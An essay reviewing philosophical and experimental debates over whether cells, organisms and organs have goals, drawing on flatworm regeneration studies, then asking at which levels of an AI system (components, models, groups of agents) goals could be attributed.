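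DiFrisco and Gawne argue that saying a body has the goal of closing a wound does not predict when healing will fail, whereas biologists who study the signals between cells can explain both success and failure. Some bacteria switch from digesting glucose to digesting lactose when glucose runs low. DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to describe this as a system with two stable states, which certain chemical mixtures also have, rather than as a decision. The two-headed flatworms fit this description well, and Durant and colleagues themselves described the voltage pattern as a switch.

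DiFrisco and Gawne also doubt that a whole organism can be the cause of what its parts do. To test a cause, an experimenter changes it and leaves other things alone, but nobody can change a whole yeast cell without changing its parts. Larger structures do influence smaller ones, through ordinary mechanisms. For example, the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane opens and closes the channels in that membrane.

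In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Ball answers that "Biological agency" criticizes a broad range of views. He agrees that showing that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency would take strong proof. Levin and Resnik, at least, do not claim this, since they expect to find a physical mechanism in every case. They reply that a person's choices can also be described as chemistry, and that nobody tries to understand software by calculating the motion of electrons. They add that researchers discovered the two-headed worms by looking for stored goals, and that knowing the molecules was not enough.

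The flatworm experiments are a fair answer to the charge that the idea of cells having goals has led to no research. They don't show that the cells have goals, because a mistaken idea can also lead to good experiments. Thinking of the system as a switch could have suggested the same test, which was to push the system briefly and see whether it stayed in its new state. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, proposes that a scientific account of agency must both show where agency fits among causes and show that explanations need it. The flatworm experiments meet the first requirement much better than the second.

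The barium experiments test the difference more directly. Barium blocks the channels that let potassium through cell membranes, and it makes a planarian flatworm's head disintegrate. The worm then grows a new head that tolerates barium, after changing the activity of only a few genes. Levin argues that flatworms never encounter barium in nature, so they cannot have evolved a response to it. He also suggests that the cells may treat barium like other causes of overexcitement, which flatworms do encounter. If so, natural selection for coping with those other causes could explain much of the result.

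Critics also object that words such as "cognition" lose their meaning if they apply to single cells. Levin replies that no generation of mindless parents had children with minds, so simpler forms of every mental ability must have existed. DiFrisco and Gawne answer that flight also evolved gradually, but saying that birds' wingless ancestors could fly a little explains nothing. They are right that gradual change does not require the same word at every stage. Djedovic avoids the problem by calling all organisms agents but reserving "cognition" for those that respond to how they take the world to be, which may differ from how it is.

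Bourrat and Barron (2026) take a middle position in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. Their test is to imagine moving a thing to a random place in its normal surroundings and ask whether it would maintain itself and reproduce. Most cells and organisms would, as would a honeybee hive. A kidney would die unless a surgeon connected it to blood vessels. They conclude that organs and most tissues are poor candidates for having goals. By this test, the goal of forming a normal face belongs to the tadpole rather than to its jaw.

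They still allow biologists to speak of an organ's purpose as shorthand, but warn that this can mislead. For example, biologists once thought worker bees existed to serve their queen, which hid how much the workers control her.

### Goals at several levels of an AI system

Levin's framework does not depend on what a system is made of, so one can look for goals in a component of a model, in the whole model, or in a group of models that work together. Goals at different levels can conflict, as they do when genes disrupt the body they are in.

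Suppose several AI agents are writing a program together. One has the task of keeping it short, and another of adding detailed error messages. The first deletes the messages and the second puts them back, so the program never settles, even though each agent pursues its goal persistently. Testing either agent alone would not reveal the problem. Conversely, a group might repair the program no matter which member someone removed, although no member had the whole program as its task. The group would then pass Nagel's test for a goal that none of its members had.

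Czégel (2025), in *Goal Assembly as a Formalism of Evolvable Design*, proposes a way to describe how the goals of parts combine. Suppose each of eight parts can settle into three states, which gives 6,561 combinations. If the parts join in pairs, and each pair settles into only three of its nine joint states, the pairs can join in the same way. Building the whole takes seven joinings with nine combinations each, so a designer has to examine only 63 in total. The formalism also covers conflict, since selection on the whole may push a part in a different direction from selection on the part alone. It assumes that each part can reach its states by itself despite disturbances.

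That assumption holds for cells, but much less for the components of a neural network. A cell in a tadpole's jaw repairs its membrane, takes in food and can move or divide. If it loses contact with its neighbors, it may survive and become cancerous. An attention head removed from a network does nothing, because it has no activity of its own. Later components sometimes compensate for its absence, but they do not restore it. A component can therefore have a function, but there is little reason to attribute a goal to it.

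A group of AI agents resembles a body of cells more closely, since each member can act alone and correct its own course. Levin holds that cells become one agent to the extent that information passes freely between them. Researchers could test whether this holds for AI agents by giving some groups shared memory and others separate memories, disturbing their work, and comparing how well each group restores it. The agents would still not rebuild themselves or one another, whereas a tadpole's cells keep themselves alive while they correct its face.
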